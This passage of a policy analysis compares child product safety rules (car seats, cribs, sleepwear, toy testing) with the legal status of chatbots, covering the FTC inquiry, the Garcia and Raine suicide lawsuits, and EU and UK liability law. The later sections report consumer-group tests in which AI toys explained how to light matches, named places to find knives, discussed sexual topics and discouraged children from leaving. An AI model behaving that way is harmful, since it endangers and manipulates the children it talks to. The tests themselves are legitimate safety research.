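The main federal effort to obtain such information has been an FTC inquiry. In September 2025, the agency ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the inquiry also covers how companies limit children's use. The FTC acted under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information from companies it has not accused of wrongdoing. This provision is separate from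 the CPSC secrecy rule, which is also numbered 6(b).

An inquiry like this can lead to a public report or enforcement cases, but it doesn't require companies to keep reporting injuries. It can also be slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4o, updated it, reversed the update and retired the model from ChatGPT in less than half that time.

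## What the rules saved and what they cost

Prevented deaths aren't recorded, so researchers have to estimate how many children a safety rule has saved. For car seats, they have records of every fatal American crash since 1975, but they still disagree about how much more protection the seats give than an ordinary seat belt. There is much less evidence on cribs.

### Car seats compared with no restraint

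NHTSA's *Children* (2026), a fact sheet on crashes in 2024, gives the agency's usual estimates that child seats in passenger cars reduce the risk of death by 71% for infants and 54% for children aged 1 to 4. In light trucks, which include SUVs and vans, the estimated reductions are 58% and 59%. All four figures come from a 1996 NHTSA study, so they describe seats made before LATCH anchors and the return of the top tether.

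The 1996 study compared toddlers' deaths with their drivers' deaths to allow for the severity of the crashes. For example, if 100 unrestrained toddlers died for every 100 of their drivers, and 46 toddlers in car seats died for every 100 of theirs, the seats would have reduced the toddlers' risk of death by 54%. The study also accounted for whether the driver wore a belt and whether the child sat in the back, but not for other differences between the crashes.

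These percentages let us estimate how many lives restraints save. If car seats reduce toddler deaths by 54%, they save about 1.2 toddlers for each one who dies in a car seat (54 divided by 46). In 2024, 46 infants and 60 children aged 1 to 3 died in child restraints. Based on NHTSA's percentages, restraints therefore saved roughly 130 to 200 children of those ages that year, depending on how many were in cars rather than light trucks.

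NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2015 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2016) estimates that restraints saved the lives of 266 children under five in 2015. NHTSA's total for 1975 to 2017 is 11,606. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Child safety*, cites a later NHTSA estimate of 408 lives saved in 2019. Car seats and the way people use them can't have improved that much in four years, so the agency probably changed its method or the ages it counted.

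### Car seats compared with seat belts

All these totals assume that a child without a car seat would have ridden unrestrained. That is fair for a baby, whom an adult seat belt can't hold safely, but a four-year-old can wear the seat belt already in the car.

IIHS reports that adult belts alone reduce the risk of death by 36% at ages 1 to 4. Of 100 children who would die unrestrained, 64 would die in adult belts and 46 in car seats, so car seats reduce deaths by 28% compared with belts. But in a 1996 study, NHTSA estimated the effectiveness of belts in cars at 47%, which would lower that figure to 13%.

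The economist Steven Levitt tested the comparison directly. Levitt (2005), in *Evidence that Seat Belts are as Effective as Child Safety Seats*, examined 37,635 children aged 2 to 6 who were in fatal crashes between 1975 and 2003:

| Restraint | Children | Died |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21,136 | 29.3% |
| Child seat | 6,835 | 18.2% |
| Lap-and-shoulder belt | 5,045 | 19.4% |
| Lap belt only | 4,619 | 16.7% |

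The groups differed in other ways. For instance, children in lap-and-shoulder belts often sat in the front, where the risk is higher. After Levitt adjusted for seating position, age, vehicle, type of impact, the driver's record and other factors, child seats and lap-and-shoulder belts each reduced the chance of death by 13.2 percentage points.

However, a database of fatal crashes is biased, because it includes every crash in which a child in a car seat dies but omits those in which the seat saves the child and nobody else dies. To avoid this, Levitt looked only at two-car crashes in which somebody in the other car died, since these enter the database whatever happens to the child. Restraints of all kinds then looked more effective, cutting deaths by 44% to 67%, but he still found no significant difference between seats and belts.

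Levitt also paid for crash tests with dummies the size of a three-year-old and a six-year-old. In lap-and-shoulder belts, the injury measurements for both dummies were well within the federal limits for child seats. But those limits cover the head, chest and knees. Doctors worry that an adult lap belt will ride up over a small child's abdomen, and the federal test doesn't measure abdominal injury.

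*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Child Safety Seats and Seat Belts* (Doyle and Levitt, 2007) compared the protection from lap-and-shoulder belts and child seats. It used police reports of crashes of all kinds, from a national sample and two states, because fatal crashes are a small and unusual minority. In the national sample, the chance of a fatal or incapacitating injury was 0.15 percentage points higher with a belt than with a child seat, and 2.65 points higher with no restraint, so the belt gave about 94% of the seat's protection.

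| Data | Children aged 2 to 6 | Belt's share of the seat's protection: worst injuries | Least serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| National sample, 1988–2004 | 46,205 | 94% | 62% |
| New Jersey, 2001–2004 | 74,971 | 98% | 83% |
| Wisconsin, 1994–2002 | 76,343 | 105% | 90% |

The differences between seats and belts in preventing the worst injuries were not statistically significant. Wisconsin hospital records matched the police reports, showing that children in seats and in lap-and-shoulder belts were about equally likely to need hospital admission. Seats did reduce the least serious injuries by about 25%. Doyle and Levitt valued that benefit at $72 million a year, compared with the roughly $200 million families spent on seats for children of these ages. They noted that the comparison left out any small effect on severe injuries, the child's comfort and the parents' time.

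Other researchers reached different conclusions. In 2006, Michael Elliott and colleagues combined the fatal crashes with a national sample of other crashes and found that seats reduced deaths by 28% compared with belts. Miller reports in *Tips from Other Journals* that the reduction was 21% when they included seriously misused seats. Levitt replied that the result disappeared when he repeated the method with a much larger sample of ordinary crashes. Earlier studies based on interviews with parents had found that boosters reduced significant injuries by about 60% at ages 4 to 7. Doyle and Levitt suspected that parents or police were misreporting, or that the earlier studies had adjusted for too few differences between families.

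A later NHTSA study of newer seats and cars, *Evaluation of Child Restraint System Effectiveness* (Pai, 2020), found no significant difference in deaths between boosters and belts at ages 4 to 8, as Levitt would have predicted. But it estimated that boosters reduced moderate-to-critical injuries by 65.5% at ages 5 to 8. That estimate is fragile because the data contained few badly injured children and the effect was not significant when four-year-olds were included. *Child restraint use and effectiveness* cites a 2019 analysis with a smaller estimate, a 30% lower risk of injury at ages 5 to 10.

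Pai's results for younger children fit Levitt's less well. At ages 3 to 5, car seats with their own harness reduced deaths by 43% compared with boosters, which rely on the car's belt. Levitt's data didn't distinguish harnessed seats from boosters, so he could have missed a benefit of the harness.

The case for car seats is very strong for babies and for any child who would otherwise ride unrestrained. From about age two, a seat probably prevents some injuries that a belt would not, but its effect on deaths is uncertain and could be small.

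### The standard and the laws on use

None of these studies measures what Standard 213 achieved. They compare children in child seats with children who were belted or unrestrained, and few children rode in child seats for most of the 1970s. Levitt cites estimates that 16% of children under four rode in them in 1974, compared with more than 82% of those aged 1 to 3 in 2002.

Car seat use increased fivefold. Even if the 1981 crash test had doubled the protection of the average seat, which is a generous assumption, the growth in use would still account for more of the lives saved.

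State laws drove part of that growth. In 1978 Tennessee became the first state to require child seats for young children, and by 1985 every state had such a law. Campaigners had started earlier. Safe Ride News' *The CPS Movement in the US 2017* (2018) describes Physicians for Automotive Safety, which the pediatrician Seymour Charles founded in the 1960s, as the first group to concentrate on teaching parents.

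Later changes to the laws give a cleaner measure of their effect because states raised their age limits at different times. *US Child Safety Seat Laws*, a study of fatal crashes from 1978 to 2011, found that a higher age limit eventually raised restraint rates by about 30 percentage points among the children it newly covered. But the study could not rule out that the seats did nothing to reduce deaths among these older children. The laws clearly changed what parents did, but whether that saved older children depends on the dispute about seat belts.

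The standard and the laws also depended on each other. Tennessee's law came before the federal crash test, so a family could obey it with a seat that would fail in a crash. The 1981 standard's separate effect is hard to estimate because several companies were already building seats that passed the test.

NHTSA's broader counts of lives saved have the same problem. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (Kahane, 2015) includes equipment that manufacturers installed before any standard required it. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) separates voluntary from required improvements and attributes 63% of the net benefits to the agency's requirements. That share covers vehicle safety standards as a whole, so the share for car seats could be quite different.

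A product standard cannot prevent many of the remaining deaths. Among children aged 1 to 3 who died in passenger vehicles in 2024 and whose restraint use police recorded, 42% were unrestrained, compared with 7% of those who survived fatal crashes. Misuse is also common. AAA's *Child Passenger Safety Week 2025* (2025) reports that technicians found mistakes in 67.1% of the seats they checked in 2024, and NHTSA's *Child Passenger Safety Week* cites a study in which 46% of caregivers had installed the seat incorrectly.

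### Cribs before and after 2011

Crib recalls fell sharply after the new standard. CPSC announced 46 recalls in the four years before the standard, and Kids In Danger's *Product Hazards* counts three in 2015. Sturdier cribs could explain the decline, but so could the end of a campaign against drop-side cribs, since CPSC could recall those cribs only once.

The yearly figure for deaths is higher after the standard, but this does not show that the standard made cribs deadlier, because the two counts cover different things. Kids In Danger gives 1,100 deaths from crib-related injuries over two decades, or 55 a year, and 284 deaths related to cribs and mattresses from 2012 to 2014, or about 95 a year. The later count includes mattresses, and the two probably also differ in how they include babies who suffocated in bedding.

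CPSC learned of the 35 structural deaths behind the crib rule over about two and a half years, or about 14 a year. About 3,500 American babies die suddenly and unexpectedly each year, many of them while asleep. Even if the new standard had prevented every structural death, that total would have fallen by less than half of one percent, well within its normal yearly variation.

Advice to parents was changing at the same time. A national campaign that began in 1994 urged parents to put babies to sleep on their backs, and the rate of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) roughly halved within a decade. In October 2011, four months after the crib standard took effect, the American Academy of Pediatrics expanded its advice on bedding and recommended against padded crib bumpers. Medical examiners were also increasingly recording suffocation as the cause of deaths they might once have attributed to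 SIDS, which raises the suffocation figures even if no more babies die.

A better test would count only entrapments in broken cribs and separate cribs built before June 2011 from those built after. Families could keep their old cribs, so the benefit would have arrived gradually. About 2.4 million new cribs are sold a year, according to the Federal Register notice of the crib rule.

Congress did not require CPSC to show that the benefits of a section 104 standard exceeded its costs. Requiring child care centres to replace their cribs looks expensive by that measure, with a possible cost of $387 million against 11 known injuries. However, CPSC's count of injuries was incomplete, and preventing a single death would matter more than preventing many injuries.

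### Pajamas and hairdryers

Reed claims larger effects for two other products. He writes that American deaths from children's clothing catching fire fell from one a week to two a year within a decade of the CPSC testing pajamas. That would be a drop of about 96%, but he gives no source or years, and "child-clothing-related" deaths include those in ordinary clothes, which the sleepwear standard didn't cover.

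The standard is older than CPSC. The Department of Commerce issued it in 1971, requiring fabric in small children's sizes to stop burning soon after a test flame was removed. Over the next decade, smoke alarms spread through American homes and fewer adults smoked, so although the standard probably saved lives, Reed's figures can't show how many.

His claim about hairdryers is easier to believe, although he gives no source for it either. At the earlier rate, 91 people would have been electrocuted in the seven years for which he reports one death. People were dying when dryers fell into water, and from 1991 UL's standard required a device that cuts the power when this happens, even if the dryer is switched off. Safer bathroom sockets must have helped too, but they came in slowly as builders put up new houses and rewired old ones. In 2011 CPSC declared dryers without such a device a substantial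 hazard, which in practice made the voluntary requirement a legal one.

The sleepwear standard also had a serious side effect. It did not specify how fabric should resist fire, and many manufacturers treated theirs with tris(2,3-dibromopropyl) phosphate (Tris). In 1977 the chemists Arlene Blum and Bruce Ames warned in *Science* that Tris caused mutations in bacteria and might cause cancer in people. The National Cancer Institute found in tests that it caused tumors in rats and mice, and CPSC banned it from children's clothing that April. A later study found a breakdown product of Tris in the urine of children who had worn treated pajamas.

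Some manufacturers switched to a closely related chemical, then abandoned it after it also turned out to cause mutations. No one knows how many cancers Tris caused, if any. The flame test had worked as intended, but it gave manufacturers a reason to add a chemical that no rule required them to test. In 1996 CPSC exempted tight-fitting sleepwear and the smallest infant sizes. Tight-fitting cotton is less likely to touch a flame and has little air beneath it to feed a fire, so it can be reasonably safe without treatment.

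### What testing costs a small maker

Judging any rule that applies before sale requires counting the harm it prevents, the products it drives off the market and what people use instead. The lost products are hard to count, as the CPSIA's testing requirements show.

A laboratory charges about the same to test a toy however many the maker plans to sell, so tests costing $1,000 would add two cents to the price of each toy in a run of 50,000 and $20 in a run of 50. The 2008 act made no general exception for small businesses, so it covered people who carved trains or sewed dolls at home, although the scandal that led to it had mostly involved mass-produced imports. Craft makers formed the Handmade Toy Alliance to campaign for relief, and CPSC repeatedly postponed enforcement of many of the testing requirements.

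Congress amended the act in August 2011. Makers with annual sales of $1 million or less could register with CPSC and skip third-party testing under some rules, including the general toy standard and the phthalate limits, if they made no more than 7,500 units of the product a year. The products still had to meet every standard, and the makers still had to certify them. This relief did not apply to the rules on cribs, pacifiers, lead paint or small parts. The amendment also exempted ordinary books from third-party testing and most second-hand children's goods from the lead limits.

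The amendment moved many small makers from third-party testing to something close to self-certification, while keeping outside tests for the hazards most likely to kill or poison a child. It came three years after the original act, and by then some makers had given up children's products and others may never have started. Products that were never launched are as hard to count as injuries that were prevented.

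### Third children and lap infants

Car seat laws may also have reduced the number of children born. Few cars can fit three child seats across the back, so a family with two children in seats may need a larger car before having a third. In *Car Seats as Contraception*, the economists Jordan Nickerson and David Solomon compared mothers in states with different age limits. They found that a woman whose two children both had to use seats was 0.73 percentage points less likely to give birth in a given year than if one had been old enough not to need a seat.

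Nickerson and Solomon found the effect only for third births, and mainly in households with a car and a man living at home, where adults were likely to fill both front seats. That pattern makes a coincidence less likely. They estimated that the laws prevented about 8,000 births in 2017, and only 57 deaths of children in crashes. The estimate of deaths prevented depends on how much safer a car seat is than a seat belt. Levitt's critics would put it higher, but it would have to be about 140 times larger to match the number of births. Crash data also can't settle how to weigh a child who was never born against one who died.

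Before they acted, American aviation regulators considered how requiring infant restraints would change the way families travel. Children under two may fly on an adult's lap without a ticket. After a 1989 crash in Sioux City, Iowa, killed a child travelling this way, safety investigators urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require a restraint for every infant. Most families would then have had to buy another ticket, and some would have driven instead, which is far more dangerous per mile.

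In 2003 the pediatric researchers Thomas Newman, Brian Johnston and David Grossman estimated that requiring safety seats for young children on planes would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in air crashes. If more than roughly 5 to 10% of the affected families drove instead, the extra road deaths would outnumber the lives saved in the air. The FAA dropped the idea in 2005 for this reason. Accident investigators doubted that so many families would switch, and nobody could test the prediction without imposing the rule. But because the rule would prevent so few deaths, even a small shift from flying to driving could have made it do more harm than good.

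## Whether the law treats a chatbot as a product

The rules on cribs, car seats and pajamas apply to physical goods. Whether similar rules cover a chatbot depends largely on how a law defines a product and what it counts as an injury. These definitions limit what a regulator can do under safety law and who can sue under liability law. A company might therefore have to pay for harm its chatbot caused even if no product regulator had the power to set a standard for it.

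| Law | What it covers | Software on its own? | Psychological harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Product Safety Act (US) | "any article" | Doubtful | Unsettled |
| Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 (UK) | "a tangible item" | No | Possibly, as a risk to health |
| Consumer Protection Act 1987 (UK) | Goods and electricity | Probably not | Yes |
| General Product Safety Regulation (EU) | "any item" | Disputed | Yes |
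| Product Liability Directive (EU) | Movable goods, electricity and software | Yes | Yes, if medically recognised |

### "Article" and "injury" in American law

CPSC's powers come from the Consumer Product Safety Act, which defines a consumer product as "any article, or component part thereof" that a company makes or distributes for consumers to buy, use or enjoy at home, at school or in recreation. A chatbot fits most of this definition, because children use chatbots at home and at school, and the definition covers things they use without paying. It excludes cars, medicines, food and several other goods that have their own regulators, but not software.

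The difficulty is that the act doesn't define "article", which usually means a physical thing. In 2015 a federal appeals court interpreted the same word in a trade law, in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission*. A company had sent digital models of teeth electronically from Pakistan to Texas, where an affiliate used them to make dental aligners. The court held that "articles" meant material things, so the trade regulator had no power over the files. That decision doesn't bind a court reading the safety act, but a chatbot company would cite it. CPSC can't settle the matter by adopting a broad reading, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws.

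The term "component part" covers software inside a physical product. If a faulty program makes a heater overheat, the heater is the article and the program is part of it. The same reasoning applies to the chatbot in an AI toy, but it would be hard to extend to ChatGPT on a phone, since the phone works without ChatGPT and comes from a different company.

The act's requirement of a "risk of injury" is less of an obstacle. *15 USC 2052* defines it as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. A chatbot that made suicide more likely would create a risk of death. Depression might count as a serious illness, though the definition doesn't mention mental health and CPSC has dealt almost entirely with physical dangers such as burns, falls and choking. Emotional dependence in a child who is otherwise well would be much harder to fit within the definition.

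If a court accepted that a chatbot is a consumer product, its maker would have to report dangerous defects and CPSC could seek a recall. A mandatory test would still be a long way off. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* explains that the agency must usually defer to voluntary standards. Section 104, the faster route that produced the new crib standard, covers only durable products for young children.

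### Tangible items in British law

British safety law is clearer on this question. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers write product safety rules and defines a product as "a tangible item". Under the Act, they can regulate a talking teddy bear but not a chatbot on a website. In 2026 the government consulted on reforms to product safety law, including proposals for AI-enabled products. *Tightening the net* (Sheridan, 2026), a briefing from a barristers' chambers, describes the AI proposals as very high-level.

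For people who have already suffered harm, the main law is the Consumer Protection Act 1987. It lets them claim compensation for a defective product without proving that the producer was at fault, but it covers only goods and electricity. In a 1996 case, an English appeal judge suggested that a disk carrying a program counts as goods but the program itself does not. On that view, the same faulty software might be a product when a shop sells it on a disk but not when a customer downloads it. The act counts damage to a person's mental condition as personal injury, so a family suing a chatbot company would have more trouble showing that the chatbot is a product than that the act covers psychological harm.

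The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, wants to change that definition. Its consultation *Product liability*, which opened on 8 October 2026, proposes to include software and AI systems, however a company supplies them, and the design features of online platforms. It also proposes a new framework for compensating psychiatric harm. Under the proposals, a court could presume that a product was defective unless the producer showed otherwise, if evidence was exceptionally hard to obtain. The commission expects to make its final recommendations in late 2027, so Parliament is unlikely to change the law before 2028.

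Until then, a family could sue for negligence, which doesn't depend on the definition of a product. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, backed by the Ministry of Justice, considers English common law flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. But the family would have to prove that the company was careless, which is hard for anyone who can't see how it built and tested the chatbot.

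### The new European rules

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, in force since December 2024, covers "any item" that consumers are likely to use, even if it is free or comes as part of a service. The item doesn't have to be tangible, but lawyers disagree about whether the regulation covers software on its own. The regulation addresses mental health more clearly than American law does. Its preamble mentions the mental health risks of digitally connected products, especially for children. Makers must also consider whether a product can learn or change. For most goods, though, the maker does its own risk analysis and keeps the documents. If the regulation covers chatbots, their makers would do the same, roughly as makers of air fryers do in Britain.

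The EU has settled the question for lawsuits. Its new Product Liability Directive names software as a product, and Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* notes that this includes AI and software updates. The directive applies whether customers download a program or use it over the internet. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so chatbots already on sale by then remain under the old rules unless a company modifies them substantially. Companies replace their models so often that the new rules will probably cover most chatbots European children use fairly soon.

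Claimants can seek compensation for medically recognised psychological harm. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if the company refuses. Freshfields' *Changes on the horizon* describes other presumptions that help consumers prove a defect or its link to an injury. For example, if a product's technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely. The company can then try to prove there was none.

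However, the directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from its definition of a product. The EU's highest court took a similar view in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that a harmful answer is also just information. A claimant could reply that the company's software composed the answer and that safer software would have composed a different one.

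### *Garcia* and the line between design and content

American courts are already considering whether a chatbot is a product. Product liability is mainly state law, and a plaintiff can claim that a product's design is defective, not just that one unit had a manufacturing fault. Courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the design's dangers against its benefits and usually considers whether the maker could have chosen a safer alternative. A plaintiff can also claim failure to warn, if the maker didn't adequately warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. Under strict liability, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness but must still prove that the defect caused the injury.

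Because strict liability applies to products and not services, chatbot companies argue that they provide a service. The first major ruling on this argument came in May 2025, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, and the defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the claims. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a case, so the ruling did not decide whether the app caused the death.

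Conway noted that courts generally do not treat ideas, images or words as products. They had rejected product liability claims over violent video games and Dungeons & Dragons, for example. But a Florida court had allowed a claim that Lyft's app was defective because it distracted a driver, since that claim concerned the app itself and not ideas in it. Conway likewise allowed Garcia to bring product liability claims over the lack of age checks and reporting tools, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to block indecent content, but not over the ideas or expressions in the conversations.

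This distinction is easy to apply to an age check, which expresses nothing. It's harder to apply to a character that stutters, declares its love or insists that it is human, because the company designed those habits but the user experiences them as words. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. A plaintiff could argue the same about almost any harmful answer, since the company could have trained its model differently. Higher courts may therefore want a narrower rule.

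Conway also allowed the failure-to-warn claim, which rested on Garcia's allegation that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. She kept Google in the case too, partly because it had supplied the app's computing power. Conway dismissed only one legal claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's output because users have a right to receive it. This defence could defeat a lawsuit even if the app is a product, since American courts have often refused to hold publishers, film-makers and game companies liable for what their audiences did later. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She relied on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney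 Barrett, who wondered whether a company makes its own expressive choice when it leaves a decision to a language model.

*Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, criticised the ruling. The objection has some force, because people read a chatbot's answers for their meaning, much as they read a book, and a law forbidding chatbots to criticise the president would surely raise a free speech problem. But even if the answers are speech, a court could still hold a company responsible for design choices that express nothing, such as leaving out an age check.

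*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early victories like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope. The companies settled with Garcia in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

### Section 230

Internet companies often rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) describes the law as protecting companies from liability for comments, ads, pictures and videos on their platforms. Under Section 230, a company is not treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If one Facebook user defames another, for instance, Facebook can normally use this defence.

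A chatbot composes its own sentences, so its maker has to argue that they came from someone else, perhaps the people who wrote the training data or the user whose question prompted the answer. Character AI could also point to the users who create many of its characters, but Garcia alleged that those characters depend mainly on the company's own programming and training data.

Families' lawyers try to avoid the defence by suing over design features instead of particular messages, as National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains. That approach has had some success against social media companies. In February 2026 a California judge tentatively refused to let TikTok use Section 230 to end the state's lawsuit over features that keep children scrolling.

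The law on chatbots is less settled than some reports suggest. In June, Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026) said that courts had rejected the defence. But Conway's order did not decide the point, and less than three weeks before Stan's article, National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) had treated it as an open question.

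### *Raine* and the cases after it

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they rely partly on the consumer expectations test, arguing that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. If the figure is right, OpenAI can cite it as evidence that its safeguard worked, but the family can ask why the conversations continued after so many warnings.

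In February 2026 a California court grouped *Raine* with eleven other cases so that one judge could handle their common questions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' breakdown of eight of them. Five concern deaths, but only two of the people who died were under 18, and the oldest was 48. A safety rule for children's products would not have covered most of these users. The court has not yet decided whether ChatGPT was defective in any of the cases.

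Other courts are considering similar claims. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a lawsuit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). That ruling was procedural, but a federal court in Florida may soon have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product. In three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it is not (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A victim's widow has told the court in the same litigation that the First Amendment does not shield the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

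State governments have taken a different approach. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight states mainly accuse the company of deception for making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Deception may be easier to prove than a design defect, because a false claim can be deceptive whether it is about a product or a service. But a company can respond to a deception lawsuit by promising less, without making its chatbot safer.

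### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle this question by passing a law. In September 2025, at a Senate hearing where bereaved parents testified, Senator Richard Blumenthal compared chatbots to a car without proper brakes. IAPP reported that Senator Josh Hawley said companies would not change until they had to face a jury. Two weeks later, Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers for defective design or failure to warn. Injured people could sue, as could state and federal attorneys general, and companies could not use their terms of service to escape liability.

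The bill would not require a company to test or certify a chatbot before release. Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Durbin is retiring then, so Hawley would need a new partner to revive it.

### Lawsuits as a substitute for rules before sale

Lawsuits can address dangers that no standard covers, such as the Rock 'n Play's angle, which matters for chatbots because they are so new. Lawsuits can also force a company to hand over internal documents, and the threat of being sued may make it more careful. Character AI restricted minors' chats well before Garcia's case could reach a trial, though it was also under political pressure.

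Causation is much harder to prove for a chatbot than for a crib. When the side of a crib comes off, an engineer can examine the broken hardware. A suicide usually has several causes, and a jury has to judge what a teenager would have done without the chatbot. The conversations are unusually detailed evidence, but they can't show that. According to Garcia's complaint, her son's therapist did not know about Character AI and blamed social media for his problems. A regulator setting a rule before sale can act on evidence that a design is dangerous in general, without establishing the cause of each death.

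Liability also does little for families if the company can't pay. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with debts of more than $50 million, and Disney made an opening bid of $20 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Law360 reports that the company blamed high development costs, while CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) also reports legal problems. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits, and people with claims must compete with other creditors for the remaining money. A start-up with few assets therefore has less to lose from a large verdict than OpenAI does, even if its chatbot is more dangerous.

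The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), expects Character AI's technology to remain in use under licence. The group wants Congress to put prevention first and keep liability as a backstop. Its policy director, Nonnecke (2026), argues in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* that companies should have a legal duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to minors. This duty is flexible enough for a product that changes every few months, but it is much vaguer than the crib standard. An engineer can measure the gap between two slats, whereas a chatbot company might not learn what counted as reasonable until a court ruled on an injury. The group would therefore also require companies to evaluate their chatbots' safety for minors and publish the results.

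American law applies both federal safety standards and liability to cribs. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, meeting a federal standard does not free a maker from liability, so a company whose crib has passed every test may still have to compensate a family if the design proves defective.

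## Toys with built-in chatbots

Under American law, an independent laboratory must test a talking teddy bear before it can be sold, just as it must test a crib. The main toy standard, ASTM F963, was voluntary until the CPSIA made it mandatory, and none of its tests covers what the bear says.

### A talking bear in the laboratory

Many of the tests imitate rough play. A technician drops the bear on a hard floor, twists and pulls its eyes and nose, and pulls at the seams to check that the stuffing stays in. If a piece comes off and fits inside a cylinder 1¼ inches wide, roughly the size of a small child's throat, a child could choke on it. CPSC lists stuffed animals among the toys it expects children under three to use, so a "3+" label doesn't necessarily exempt a bear from the small-parts test.

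The laboratory also checks that a small child cannot get at the batteries without a tool and that the batteries do not overheat. It tests the paint and plastic for lead, cadmium and other toxic elements, and checks that the fur does not burn too quickly. F963's only requirement for the bear's voice is a volume limit, which for most toys is about 85 decibels at a distance of 50 centimetres.

A laboratory could therefore pass a toy bear that explains how to light a match, and the maker's certificate would be accurate. Older talking toys hardly needed a rule about speech, because a doll with a dozen recorded phrases says the same things to every child and a parent can hear them all in a minute. A generative model composes new sentences in each conversation, so nobody can hear them all in advance.

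### What the toys told testers

Much of the public evidence on AI toys comes from the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that publishes an annual report on toy hazards, *Trouble in Toyland*. The 2025 edition covered four AI toys marketed for children aged 3 to 12. Data Privacy and Security Insider lists them as Curio's Grok (a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's chatbot), FoloToy's Kumma (a teddy bear), Miko 3 (a robot) and Robot MINI (a small plastic robot).

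Three of the toys told researchers where to find dangerous objects such as plastic bags, matches or knives, according to TechRadar's *AI teddy bears spark fresh 'Funzo' fears*. FlowingData (2025) quotes PIRG's finding that two toys sometimes discouraged testers from leaving when they said they had to go. Kumma, a teddy bear, had the weakest safeguards. The National (2025) reports that the bear gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexual topics in conversations that lasted more than ten minutes.

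PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 edition. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes the results for five of them:

| Toy | What PIRG found in 2026 |
|---|---|
| GoLabs AI Panda | Sexually explicit answers, ten places to look for knives, and steps for lighting a match |
| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | Sexually explicit answers, and where to find bleach, batteries, knives and plastic bags |
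| FoloToy Kumma | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones |
| Curio Grok | Listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on |
| Ropet Kamomo | Listened whenever it was on, and took photographs unexpectedly |

The filters in the panda and the bunny became less reliable as the conversations continued, so a short check before sale could easily have missed the problem. A useful test would have to be long, like the shaking test for cribs.

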